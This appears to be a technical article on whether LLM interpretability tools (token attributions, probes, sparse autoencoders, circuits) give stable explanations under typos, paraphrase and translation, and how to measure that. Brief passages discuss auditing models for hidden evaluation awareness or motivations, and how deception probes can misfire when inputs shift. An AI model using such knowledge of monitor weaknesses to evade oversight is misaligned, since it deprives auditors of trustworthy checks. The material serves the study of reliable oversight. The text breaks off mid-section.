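# How stable interpretability tools for large language models are when real inputs vary

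## Interpretability tools and the ways real inputs vary

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out how an AI model arrives at its output. The explanation a tool returns for a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding agents, may be a list of the words that mattered, a set of internal features, a sub-network, a direction in the model's internal space, or a description in ordinary English. Researchers build these tools to study how models work, and safety auditors use them to look for things that a model's replies do not reveal. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) name two such things in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*: a model's unspoken awareness that someone is evaluating it, and hidden motivations.

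Many experiments with interpretability tools use short, clean prompts written by researchers. Users misspell words, switch languages, paste in long documents and carry on conversations for dozens of turns. An explanation that holds for the researchers' prompts may not hold for users' inputs. A tool's stability is how little its output changes when the input varies in a specified way.

### What the tools take in and give back

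A language model does not process letters or whole words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the small open model Llama-3-8B. In each layer an attention block carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. This running sum is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write one layer's update as

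$x^{l+1} = x^l + A(x^l) + F(x^l + A(x^l))$

where $x^l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, $A$ is the attention block and $F$ the feed-forward block. The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

Token attributions score each input token by how much it contributed to a chosen output, such as the word "yes". Some methods delete a token and record how much the probability of that output falls. Others compute a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the token's vector changes.

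A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that takes an activation and rewrites it as a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has numbers. Researchers often label a feature, for example as "food", after looking at the text that activates it.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a given task. To find one, they run the model on pairs of prompts, one that produces the behaviour and an altered version that does not. They swap activations between the two runs to estimate how much each connection matters, then combine these scores over many pairs and keep the connections that score highest.

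A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as truth, deception or harmful intent. The trained probe then scores new activations. Zhang and colleagues caution that high accuracy proves the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change the text it generates. They usually compute it by taking the average activation on prompts that elicit, say, honesty and subtracting the average on prompts that elicit the opposite.

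An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activation, usually with a question about it, and describes the activation in a sentence or a paragraph. Some developers train verbalizers on questions and answers, while others train them to write descriptions that a second network can use to rebuild the activation. Researchers can also skip the activations and ask a model to explain its own answer.

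### How real inputs vary

Realistic input variation means the changes that ordinary use brings to an input. The table applies eight kinds of it to one question, "Was the Eiffel Tower finished before 1900?" (The builders finished it in 1889.)

| Kind of change | Example | Does the right answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | "Was the Eifel Tower finsihed before 1900" | Yes, unless the slip produces a different word or number |
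| Rewording | "Had builders completed the Eiffel Tower before 1900?" | Yes, if the paraphrase is accurate |
| Template | "True or false: the Eiffel Tower dates from before 1900." | Yes, though the reply is now "true" instead of "yes" |
| Language | "La tour Eiffel était-elle achevée avant 1900 ?" | Yes, if the translation is accurate |
| Formatting | The question as an item in a bulleted list | Yes |
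| Added context | The question after a paragraph about hotels in Paris | Yes, if the context is irrelevant |
| Length | The question at the end of a fifty-page history | Usually, but the document may bear on it |
| Number of turns | The question after twenty earlier exchanges | It depends on what the user set up earlier |

A meaning-preserving edit changes a text's wording or form but not what it says, so the right answer stays the same. Typos, rewording, translation and reformatting normally qualify. So does changing the template, the fixed sentence pattern whose slots researchers fill to make many prompts for one task. Adding the paragraph about hotels does not strictly qualify, because the text now says more, although the right answer stays the same. Long documents and earlier turns can contain facts or instructions that should change the answer. They can also make the input very different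 from anything the tool's builders used, which researchers call distribution shift.

Studies of "noisy" text differ in which edits they group together. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) separates synonym swaps and back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) from destructive edits such as deleting or shuffling words. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies typos and synonyms alongside random and shuffled tokens. The type of edit affects how to interpret a stable explanation. If someone deletes the "not" from "not a good film", an unchanged explanation would be worrying because the meaning has changed.

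An edit that a human reader barely notices can change the tokens a model receives. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", a single token that becomes two, "you" and "neg", when misspelled as "youneg". The extra token moves every later token along by one position, and a tool that returns one score per token returns one more score. To separate the effect of the misspelling from the effect of the extra token, Tsuji and colleagues also fed their models correctly spelled words split in unusual ways, such as "y" and "oung".

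An adversarial input is one that somebody searched for or designed to make a system fail. The edit itself may look ordinary. A user might naturally write "movie" instead of "film", but the same swap is part of an attack if a program tried four hundred swaps and kept that one because it caused a failure. Chan and colleagues compared random and adversarial edits in the small model GPT-2. They replaced up to 30% of tokens, at the same positions each time, either at random or with an attack that uses gradients to pick the most harmful replacements. Negative log-likelihood, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text, rose from 3.92 on clean text to 8.52 with random replacements and 11.03 with the attack. An attack can therefore prove that a failure exists, but it is little guide to how often ordinary users would run into it.

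### Three reasons why an explanation can change

A token attribution method might put most of the weight on "Eiffel" and "1900" for the original question about the Eiffel Tower, but on "completed" for the paraphrase, "Had builders completed the Eiffel Tower before 1900?" This difference could mean that the method is unreliable, but there are two other possible explanations to exclude first.

Explanations of an original input and its paraphrase can differ because the model's answer changed. If it replied "yes" to the original and "no" to the paraphrase, the two explanations concern different outputs and need not agree. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) either renamed the characters or reformatted the numbers in 677 grade-school mathematics problems, changing "60%" to "60 percent", for example. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters solved the original but failed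 the variant in 28.8% to 45.1% of the pairs. Reformatting numbers did more harm than renaming characters in all three. These models are small, however. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests of four models on 4,473 variants of 100 such problems, in which the stronger models coped well with surface changes that preserved meaning. Flipped answers are probably a bigger problem in interpretability experiments, many of which use small models, than in an audit of a leading model.

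The computation may also have changed even though the answer stayed the same. For the original wording, the model might recall the date 1889 and compare it with 1900. For the paraphrase, it might rely on a loose association between the tower and the nineteenth century, or on a tendency to agree with questions of that form. All three computations produce "yes", but an accurate tool would have to explain the two answers differently, and a test that counts every difference as an error would wrongly lower its score.

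Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object to a line of research that had concluded attribution methods were fragile. Those studies required the model to give the same label before and after the input was edited, and took this as a sign that its reasoning had not changed. But an unchanged label is very weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because a model that picked between two labels at random would still give the same one half the time.

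Ju and colleagues then built a model whose reasoning was partly visible without any attribution method. One component selected about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and a second component classified the review as positive or negative using only those words. The researchers searched for synonym swaps that changed the selection but not the classification. With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of the sentences had a version in which none of the selected words matched the original selection, even when synonyms counted as matches. With 20% changed, the figure was 50.5%. These results refute the assumption that the same classification means the same reasoning, but the percentages come from an adversarial search on a purpose-built model and do not carry over to ordinary paraphrases of chatbot prompts.

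Typos provide a less contrived case. Tsuji and colleagues gave models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). With one typo in the definition, Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, still found the right word 86% of the time. The researchers then switched off the 0.5% of its neurons (single units in the feed-forward blocks) that responded most specifically to misspelling. Accuracy on the misspelled definitions fell to 73%, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons did not lower it. So part of the model's processing of a misspelled prompt repairs the typo, and a tool that detects this extra processing is working correctly. These neurons also do other work, since switching them off lowered accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%.

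The remaining possibility is that the model reached the same answer by the same computation and only the tool's description changed, in which case the tool is at fault. A method that samples random deletions may have drawn an unrepresentative sample, a gradient may be a poor approximation at one of the two points, or a verbalizer may have produced different words for the same activation.

Telling these cases apart is the main difficulty in this area of research. It is easy to check whether the answer changed, but checking whether the computation changed requires a way to observe the computation, which is what the tool was supposed to provide. Sameness is also a matter of degree, since any edit to the tokens alters at least some of the activations, and a researcher has to decide which differences count. As partial remedies, Ju and colleagues suggest testing tools on adversarially trained models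 and excluding low-confidence predictions, where they say the model's reasoning is more erratic.

### Stability and faithfulness

Faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model computes, is separate from stability. For example, a tool that named the first token as the most important one for every prompt and every model would give the same output despite any typo, translation or added document. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation like this is the best possible one if judged by stability alone, but is vacuous. A deception probe that returned a low score for every conversation would have the same defect, which would be harder to spot.

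A tool can also be faithful but unstable. If a model switches between two routes as the wording changes, a faithful tool's explanations will change too, and smoothing out the differences would hide that switch. But stability and faithfulness do not always conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over a small neighbourhood of the input, in moderation, usually improved both.

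Faithfulness is the harder of the two to establish. One common test keeps only the words that an explanation selects and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Another deletes those words and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose a model classifies "a superb and wonderful film" as positive, and the explanation selects only "superb". The prediction may well stay the same with "superb" alone, which counts in the explanation's favour. It may also stay the same without "superb", because "wonderful" is still there, which counts against the explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests, and a third based on the size of changes in the output, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of test must be justified by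 the intended use.

Explanations in words can also mislead, because fluent text is easy to believe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a verbalizer's report that a model is deciding to soften bad news. Such a report is highly plausible but may be unfaithful.

Oversight needs faithful explanations because an auditor who acts on a wrong account of the model will fix the wrong thing or approve the wrong system. It also needs stable ones, because auditors look at a few inputs and draw conclusions about many. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a loan applicant who learns that a larger bank balance would have won her the loan. She assumes that the advice will still be good in two years and that it applies to people much like her. Whether it does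 depends on the shape of the bank's decision rule, which the explanation doesn't show. Günther and colleagues want providers to state, alongside each explanation, the range of inputs over which it holds. An auditor who inspects a model on two hundred tidy prompts is in a similar position to the applicant. If an explanation doesn't hold for other wordings, it matters little to her whether the tool is poor or the model works differently on them.

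Evidence of faithfulness on one set of inputs does not fill this gap. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the usual checks on a circuit, such as whether it reproduces the model's behaviour, assess the circuit that researchers found but not whether they would find it again from other data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that without such reproducibility, an apparent discovery of faulty reasoning may be noise. They also show that a finding from a narrow set of inputs can have more than one explanation. In their example, a neuron leads a translation model to choose the masculine form in Spanish, in a toy dataset where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to the profession, in which case the model is biased, or to a statement that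 the person is male, in which case it is translating correctly. The dataset cannot show which, so an auditor would have to try sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not.

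## How to measure whether an explanation is stable

To test whether an explanation is stable, researchers run the same tool on an original input and an edited version of it, then measure how much the two outputs differ. To interpret this difference, they need to know how the edit changed the text and the model's answer, and how much the outputs would differ for reasons unrelated to the edit. The choices researchers make in this process can determine whether a tool looks stable.

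### Choosing the edits and checking their meaning

The strength of an edit is usually given as a percentage of characters, words or tokens, and these percentages are not comparable with one another. If typos hit 5% of characters at random, about 23% of five-letter words will contain at least one. Chan and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms at a 5% rate raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood from 3.92 to 4.21, whereas typos at a 5% rate raised it to 5.91. A tool whose explanations stay stable under "5% synonyms" but not "5% typos" may therefore have faced a much bigger disturbance the second time. Testing several strengths, as *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* does with rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, at least shows whether the explanations change gradually or break down suddenly.

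Someone then has to check that the edit preserved the meaning. A language model can write paraphrases quickly, but it can drop important details. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a test of models on clinical questions, GPT-4o-mini was told to write three paraphrases of each question and keep every clinical detail. One question described a newborn with "micrognathia, cleft palate" (a small jaw and a gap in the roof of the mouth) and a heart defect. One paraphrase reduced this to "distinct facial features" and the heart defect, and the model being tested changed its answer. The test counted this as instability, although a doctor given the vaguer description might have changed her mind too. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the models under test, and the researchers warn that its style of paraphrasing may have biased the scores. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) scores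 only paraphrases that the researchers had verified as preserving the meaning.

### When the model's answer changes

Because explanations of different answers need not agree, a stability test has to separate out the pairs in which the answer changed. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, a benchmark for explanations of image classifiers, deal with this by filtering. For an edit $\tau$, they keep only the pairs

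$D_\tau = \{(x, \tau(x)) : \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(\tau(x))\}$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's list of scores and $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest one. This is prediction-invariance filtering. They report the share of pairs that survive it, the retention rate, next to every stability score.

Retention can be very low. On average, 34.5% of pairs survived added noise, 30.9% survived a 15-degree rotation, and 0.1% survived a 20-pixel sideways shift, partly because the classifiers had not been fine-tuned for two of the three image collections. The exact rates are uncertain. The paper reports an average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet, but the highest rates it lists for the five kinds of edit average only 41%, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right as labelled. Still, without the filter, a study in such conditions would mostly compare explanations of one class with explanations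 of another.

Applying the filter to a language model requires a definition of "the same answer". This is easy for yes-or-no questions, but for free text somebody has to judge whether two replies mean the same thing. Chatbots also normally pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) removes this randomness by always taking the most probable next token, so any remaining difference comes from the wording of the prompt.

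The filter may discard the cases an auditor most needs to understand. Suppose that a small rewording turns a model's refusal of a harmful request into compliance. A good tool should show what changed inside the model, but after filtering, a tool that gave the same explanation for both responses would not be penalized. Huang, Zhao and colleagues therefore count two kinds of failure in *SAFARI*, a method for testing explanations of image classifiers: the prediction stays the same but the explanation changes, or the prediction changes but the explanation stays the same. They treat two explanations as inconsistent if the correlation between them is below 0.4 and as consistent if it is above 0.6.

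Filtering also selects for easy inputs. If one model keeps its answer on 95% of pairs and another on 40%, their filtered scores come from different sets of texts, and the second model's set contains only the inputs it handles robustly. The filter also keeps a pair if the model's confidence falls from 99% to 51%, because the top class is the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge this and leave open how much limiting changes in confidence would alter their scores.

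It is therefore better to report stability with and without the filter, along with how often the answer changed and in which direction. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines separate rates for right answers that become wrong under paraphrase and wrong answers that become right. If these changes roughly cancel out, accuracy barely changes, even though many explanations are now about a different answer.

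### Lining up two explanations

Some interpretability outputs are easy to compare across versions of an input. A probe returns one number, a sparse autoencoder draws its features from a fixed dictionary, and a circuit is a selection from a fixed list of components. Token attributions are harder to compare because a paraphrase contains different tokens. When a typo splits a word into two tokens, a researcher can add their scores and assign the total to the original word. But rewording and translation leave no record of which new tokens correspond to which original ones.

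One solution is a word aligner, a program that finds pairs of words with similar meanings in two parallel sentences. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, ran attribution methods on English sentences and their translations, then used an aligner to carry the scores back to the English words. If "8pm" corresponds to "20 Uhr" in German, its transferred score is

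$\bar{\omega}_{\text{8pm}} = \omega_{\text{20}} + \omega_{\text{Uhr}}$

where $\omega$ is the score that the method gave to each German word. Zaman and Belinkov then calculated the rank correlation between the English scores and the transferred ones. They present the result as a measure of faithfulness, but it is really a measure of stability, since a method that always favoured nouns would do well on it.

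The aligner's mistakes lower the attribution method's measured stability, and so can small decisions about how to summarise scores. Zaman and Belinkov tested a method that multiplies each input by its gradient, which gives a number for every dimension of a word's vector. The correlation between languages was 0.06 when they averaged these numbers and 0.72 when they took the square root of the sum of their squares. Averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel, while squaring discards the signs, so the more stable version also gives less detailed information.

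A stable explanation can look unstable if the explanations being compared are poorly aligned. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared explanations pixel by pixel without undoing the rotation, so an explanation that correctly highlighted a dog in its new position would have received a lower stability score. This is probably part of the reason they found explanations less stable under rotation than under noise.

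### Measuring the distance

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed an early and influential measure, the local Lipschitz ratio. Write $e(x)$ for the explanation of an input $x$, as a list of numbers. The ratio is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, among inputs no further than $\epsilon$ away:

$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon} \dfrac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$

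If the explanation changes by 0.6 when the input changes by 0.1, the ratio of the two changes is 6. In one example, a classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 before a barely visible edit and 0.7307 after it, yet the explanations looked very different.

The denominator is hard to define for text because there is no natural distance between words such as "film" and "movie". Counting changed letters gives a different ratio from comparing the words' vectors. Where inputs cannot vary smoothly, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum ratio over a finite set of examples. They also point out that no value of the ratio is ideal in itself, so it is only useful for comparing tools. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP* (2021) used it to compare tools on 35 documents with 15 variants of each.

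The ratio also penalises a tool for reporting a real change inside the model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, replace the change in the input with the change in the model's internal representation, $h(x)$:

$\text{RRS} = \max_{x'} \dfrac{\left\lVert \frac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left( \left\lVert \frac{h(x) - h(x')}{h(x)} \right\rVert, \epsilon_{\min} \right)}$

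The maximum covers small edits that leave the predicted class unchanged, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An explanation can now change a lot without penalty, as long as the representation also changes a lot. One drawback of dividing by $e(x)$ is that a score rising from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a 900% change, even if both values are too small to matter.

Other measures compare only the highest-scoring items. Take a 40-token prompt and a paraphrase of it, aligned so that the same 40 items receive scores in both. The tool's top-ten lists for the two versions have seven tokens in common. If each list has $k$ tokens and they share $r$, then

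$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \dfrac{r}{k} = \dfrac{7}{10} = 0.7 \qquad \text{Jaccard index} = \dfrac{r}{2k - r} = \dfrac{7}{13} \approx 0.54$

The Jaccard index is lower because it divides by all 13 distinct tokens in the two lists, of which seven are shared and three are unique to each list. Both measures ignore order, so neither would change if the top token fell to tenth place.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. Without ties, it is

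$\rho = 1 - \dfrac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$

where $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of tokens. Its weakness is that swapping the tokens ranked 35th and 40th costs as much as swapping those ranked 1st and 6th, though only the second swap would matter to most readers. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found a large gap between the two approaches for Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image. On ImageNet, its average rank correlation was 0.97, but the Jaccard index for its 100 highest values was only 0.31.

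The flip rate is the share of inputs for which the single most important item changes:

$\text{FR} = \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ \text{top}(x_i) \neq \text{top}(\tilde{x}_i) \right]$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the edited version of $x_i$, and the bracket is 1 if the top items differ and 0 otherwise. This measure is easy to understand, but it counts a swap between two nearly tied words the same as a complete change of explanation. It also depends on how words are matched between the two versions. The formula in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* identifies the top word by its position, so, read literally, it would record a flip if deleting an earlier word moved the top word one place to the left. Matching words by spelling would avoid this, but would record a flip whenever a typo changed the top word.

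For probes, researchers often report the change in AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

$\Delta\text{AUROC} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{varied}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{original}}$

AUROC does not detect a shift that moves all the scores together. Suppose a deception probe scores honest replies at about 0.2 and deceptive ones at about 0.7, and any score above 0.5 sets off an alarm. If translating the prompts raises these scores to 0.6 and 0.9, AUROC remains perfect, but every honest reply sets off the alarm.

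The choice of similarity measure can affect an explanation's measured stability more than the edit to the input does. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of heartburn. The similarity between the explanations before and after the edit ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. The lowest figure came from what they call Kendall's tau, though the formula they print counts the positions at which two lists differ. One new word at the top of a list can therefore shift every other word and reduce the similarity to almost zero.

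Burger and colleagues also ran an adversarial search for word swaps that would push the similarity of two explanations below 50%. With the ordinary Jaccard index, the search succeeded on 98% of the symptom descriptions they tried. When they gave partial credit for synonyms, so that "vomit" and "puked" nearly matched, only 8% still counted as successes. They recommend rank-biased overlap, which compares the two lists at every depth and gives most weight to the top:

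$\text{RBO} = (1 - p) \sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{d-1} \, \dfrac{\lvert A_{:d} \cap B_{:d} \rvert}{d}$

$A_{:d}$ and $B_{:d}$ are the first $d$ items of each list. The researcher must choose $p$ between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more of the weight on the first few items.

### Comparing the result with a baseline

An overlap of 0.7 sounds good, but some overlap arises by luck. Two random lists of $k$ tokens from a prompt of $n$ tokens share $k^2/n$ on average, which is 2.5 tokens for top-ten lists in a 40-token prompt. They would share seven or more only about six times in 10,000. Kuncheva's consistency index, which the researchers in *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) used to compare sets of genes, corrects for this:

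$I = \dfrac{rn - k^2}{k(n - k)}$

The measure equals 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. The table shows its value for the same two lists in prompts of different lengths.

| Tokens in the prompt | Top-ten overlap | Jaccard index | Tokens shared by luck, on average | Consistency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 6.7 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.025 | 0.70 |

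In the 15-token prompt, the tool did hardly better than a random list. The correction can also show that a low score is well above chance. In Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's ImageNet tests, Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had an average Jaccard index of 0.06. This means that about 11 out of 100 values were shared, whereas two random selections of 100 from the 150,528 values in each explanation would share 0.07 on average.

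Random lists are a lenient baseline, however, because they are as likely to include "the" as "Eiffel". A tool that tended to pick rare words would easily beat them, even if it used no information about the model. A harder baseline is the overlap the same tool achieves on an untrained model, which has no learned reasoning to explain.

Running the tool twice on the unedited input gives another baseline. LIME, an attribution method, fits a simple model to a classifier's answers on randomly altered copies of a text, so its output varies from run to run. Burger and colleagues attribute the near-100% success of their attacks under Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, to this variation, not to the word swaps. If two runs on identical text share eight of their top ten tokens, and seven are shared after a paraphrase, then the paraphrase changed the top ten only slightly more than rerunning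 the tool did.

A stability score also depends on which texts were in the test, and bootstrap resampling estimates by how much. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* resampled pairs of original and edited texts 10,000 times and recalculated the flip rate each time to get a 95% confidence interval. Researchers can also use the bootstrap to rebuild the tool itself from resampled data, which matters for circuits in particular.

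### Average, worst and probable cases

Researchers can combine the same distances in different ways to answer different questions. An average over many edits describes typical behaviour, but it doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts, which matters for a prompt used in a safety decision. An average flip rate of 10%, for example, could mean that every prompt is slightly fragile or that a tenth of the prompts always fail.

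A worst-case measure looks for the single most damaging edit. In *SAFARI*, Huang and colleagues define it for explanations that change although the prediction holds as

$\max_{x' \in B(x, r)} D(e(x), e(x')) \quad \text{such that the prediction stays the same}$

where $B(x, r)$ contains every image within distance $r$ of the original and $D$ is the distance between explanations. For the opposite failure, they look for the smallest $D$ among images that change the prediction. To search, they use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most damaging edits found so far, recombines them and adds small random changes. On photographs of faces, it found a largest distance of 3.204, compared with 0.013 for the same number of purely random edits. So a handful of random edits is poor evidence that no harmful edit exists.

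A probabilistic measure asks how common failures are:

$P_F(x) = \int_{B(x, r)} \mathbf{1}[x' \in F] \, q(x') \, dx'$

$F$ is the set of edited inputs on which the explanation fails, and $q$ describes how likely each edit is. When failures are rare, random sampling almost never finds one. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the probability of failure in stages, each conditional on reaching the one before. Five stages with a 10% chance each give an overall probability of one in 100,000, and each stage is common enough to sample. For handwritten digits, where the explanation failed about once in 200,000 edits, this method needed 15,000 samples, compared with 11 million for random sampling at the same precision.

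The worst case and the probability of failure can lead to different conclusions about stability. When Huang and colleagues trained a face classifier with a penalty on large gradients, the worst correlation they found between original and edited explanations barely changed, from 0.08 to 0.06. But the estimated probability of a failure fell from about 4 in 10 billion to less than 1 in 10^30. Bad edits still existed but were much less likely to occur by accident, which would reassure someone worried about ordinary noise but not someone worried about attackers.

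Applying this to language is difficult because nobody knows $q$ for real users, and a ball of slightly noisy images has no obvious counterpart in text. Researchers usually settle for a finite set of paraphrases. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, for example, has one score for how often the model's predictions change and another for whether any paraphrase switches its answer between correct and incorrect. The second is a worst-case score, which depends on how many paraphrases are tried. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of changing an explanation, 14% of prompts will show a change with three paraphrases and 64% with twenty. A worst-case score for text is therefore hard to interpret without the number of paraphrases tried.

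### Finding out whether the model or the tool changed

Occasionally, the model cannot be the cause of an unstable explanation. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a tool that ranks a model's attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) in response to a text query. The researchers reworded the queries and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.50 with one text-embedding model, which turns the queries into vectors, and 0.85 with a better one. The attention heads were the same throughout, so the instability came from the tool.

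When the edit is to the model's own input, researchers need to measure the model separately. Chan and colleagues did this at several levels, with 300 passages from Wikipedia and six kinds of edit. They recorded the models' outputs, the similarity of the hidden states (the activations at each layer) and the behaviour of individual attention heads. For the hidden states they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $a$ be a table of activations for the clean text, with a row for each token, and $\tilde{a}$ the same for the edited text. After subtracting each column's average to get $a_c$ and $\tilde{a}_c$,

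$\text{CKA} = \dfrac{\lVert a_c^{\top} \tilde{a}_c \rVert_F^2}{\lVert a_c^{\top} a_c \rVert_F \, \lVert \tilde{a}_c^{\top} \tilde{a}_c \rVert_F}$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tokens have the same geometric arrangement in both versions.

The results sometimes differed between levels. At a 30% rate, random token swaps and random word swaps changed GPT-2's generated text by almost the same amount (0.577 for tokens and 0.569 for words, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the negative log-likelihood was 8.57 for tokens and 7.38 for words. Someone who looked only at the generated text would have judged the two edits about equally disruptive.

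A stability study could add the measurements used by Chan and colleagues to its own, although they did not test an explanation tool. If the explanation of an unchanged answer shifts while the outputs and hidden states barely change, the tool is the most likely cause. If the hidden states change a lot, the explanation may correctly reflect a different computation, and the stability score alone cannot distinguish this from a fault in the tool.

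Measures that compare hidden states can also mislead. CKA compares activations row by row, and typos and synonyms can shift the rows so that they no longer correspond to the same words. Chan and colleagues cut all the passages to 128 tokens, which makes the tables the same size but does not align their words, so their low similarity scores for typos reflect both misalignment and real changes in the model's activations. CKA can also miss changes that matter. It stays at exactly 1 if every activation rotates in the same way, even though a probe that reads one fixed direction could stop working.

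A large movement in the hidden states also does not show that anything important changed. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics problems containing typos, scanning errors and similar noise. At each layer, they measured how far the average hidden state had moved. They also replaced the hidden state in the noisy run with the one from the clean run (activation patching) and counted how many failed answers this corrected. In the two models with the most reliable patching results, patching tended to help least at the layers that had moved most, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Because neighbouring layers behave similarly, the researchers estimated an effective sample size of only three to five, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

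Patching is the better test of whether a change mattered, but it needs a baseline too. Labiosa and colleagues patched every layer at once to find the best possible recovery, and patched in random noise to find the worst. Three of their five main models recovered fewer than 80% of the failed answers with every layer patched, so the researchers treated those results as exploratory. Mismatched tokens may be one reason. Chan and colleagues avoided that problem by patching only after token swaps and shuffles, which keep the number of tokens the same. However, this leaves out typos and synonyms, the edits closest to what users write.

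## Token attributions under typos and paraphrase

Token attributions are probably the easiest interpretability output to show to a non-specialist, because software can highlight the words that contributed most to an answer. Whether a typo or paraphrase shifts the highlighting depends partly on how the attributions are calculated.

### How three methods score tokens

Leave-one-out occlusion deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. For a text $x$ with predicted label $\hat{y}$, the score of word $w_i$ is

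$\text{Imp}(w_i; x) = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x_{-i})$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. Suppose a model gives "a superb and wonderful film" a 0.97 probability of being a positive review.

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Score of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| superb | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| and | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| wonderful | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.96 | 0.01 |

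The top word is "wonderful". Occlusion takes $n + 1$ runs of the model for a text of $n$ words and needs no access to the model's internals, so customers can use it on a model that they reach only over the internet.

The scores in the table add up to 0.08. Suppose that deleting both adjectives would lower the probability by 0.42, to 0.55. Occlusion misses most of this drop because when one adjective is deleted, the other keeps the probability high.

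Shapley-style scores, which most people compute with a tool called SHAP, get round this by testing each token in many different contexts:

$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \dfrac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!} \left[ f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S) \right]$

Here $N$ is the set of all tokens, and $f(x_S)$ is the model's output when every token outside $S$ is masked. The formula amounts to revealing the tokens in every order and averaging how much the output changes when token $i$ appears. If only the two adjectives are hidden at the start, "superb" adds 0.38 when it appears first (from 0.55 to 0.93) and 0.03 when it appears second (from 0.94 to 0.97), an average of 0.205. The same calculation gives "wonderful" 0.215, and the two scores add up to the full change of 0.42. A 40-token prompt has about a trillion subsets, so practical tools sample a small number of them, which makes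 their scores vary from run to run.

Integrated gradients works on the tokens' vectors. It starts from a baseline $x_0$, usually vectors of zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:
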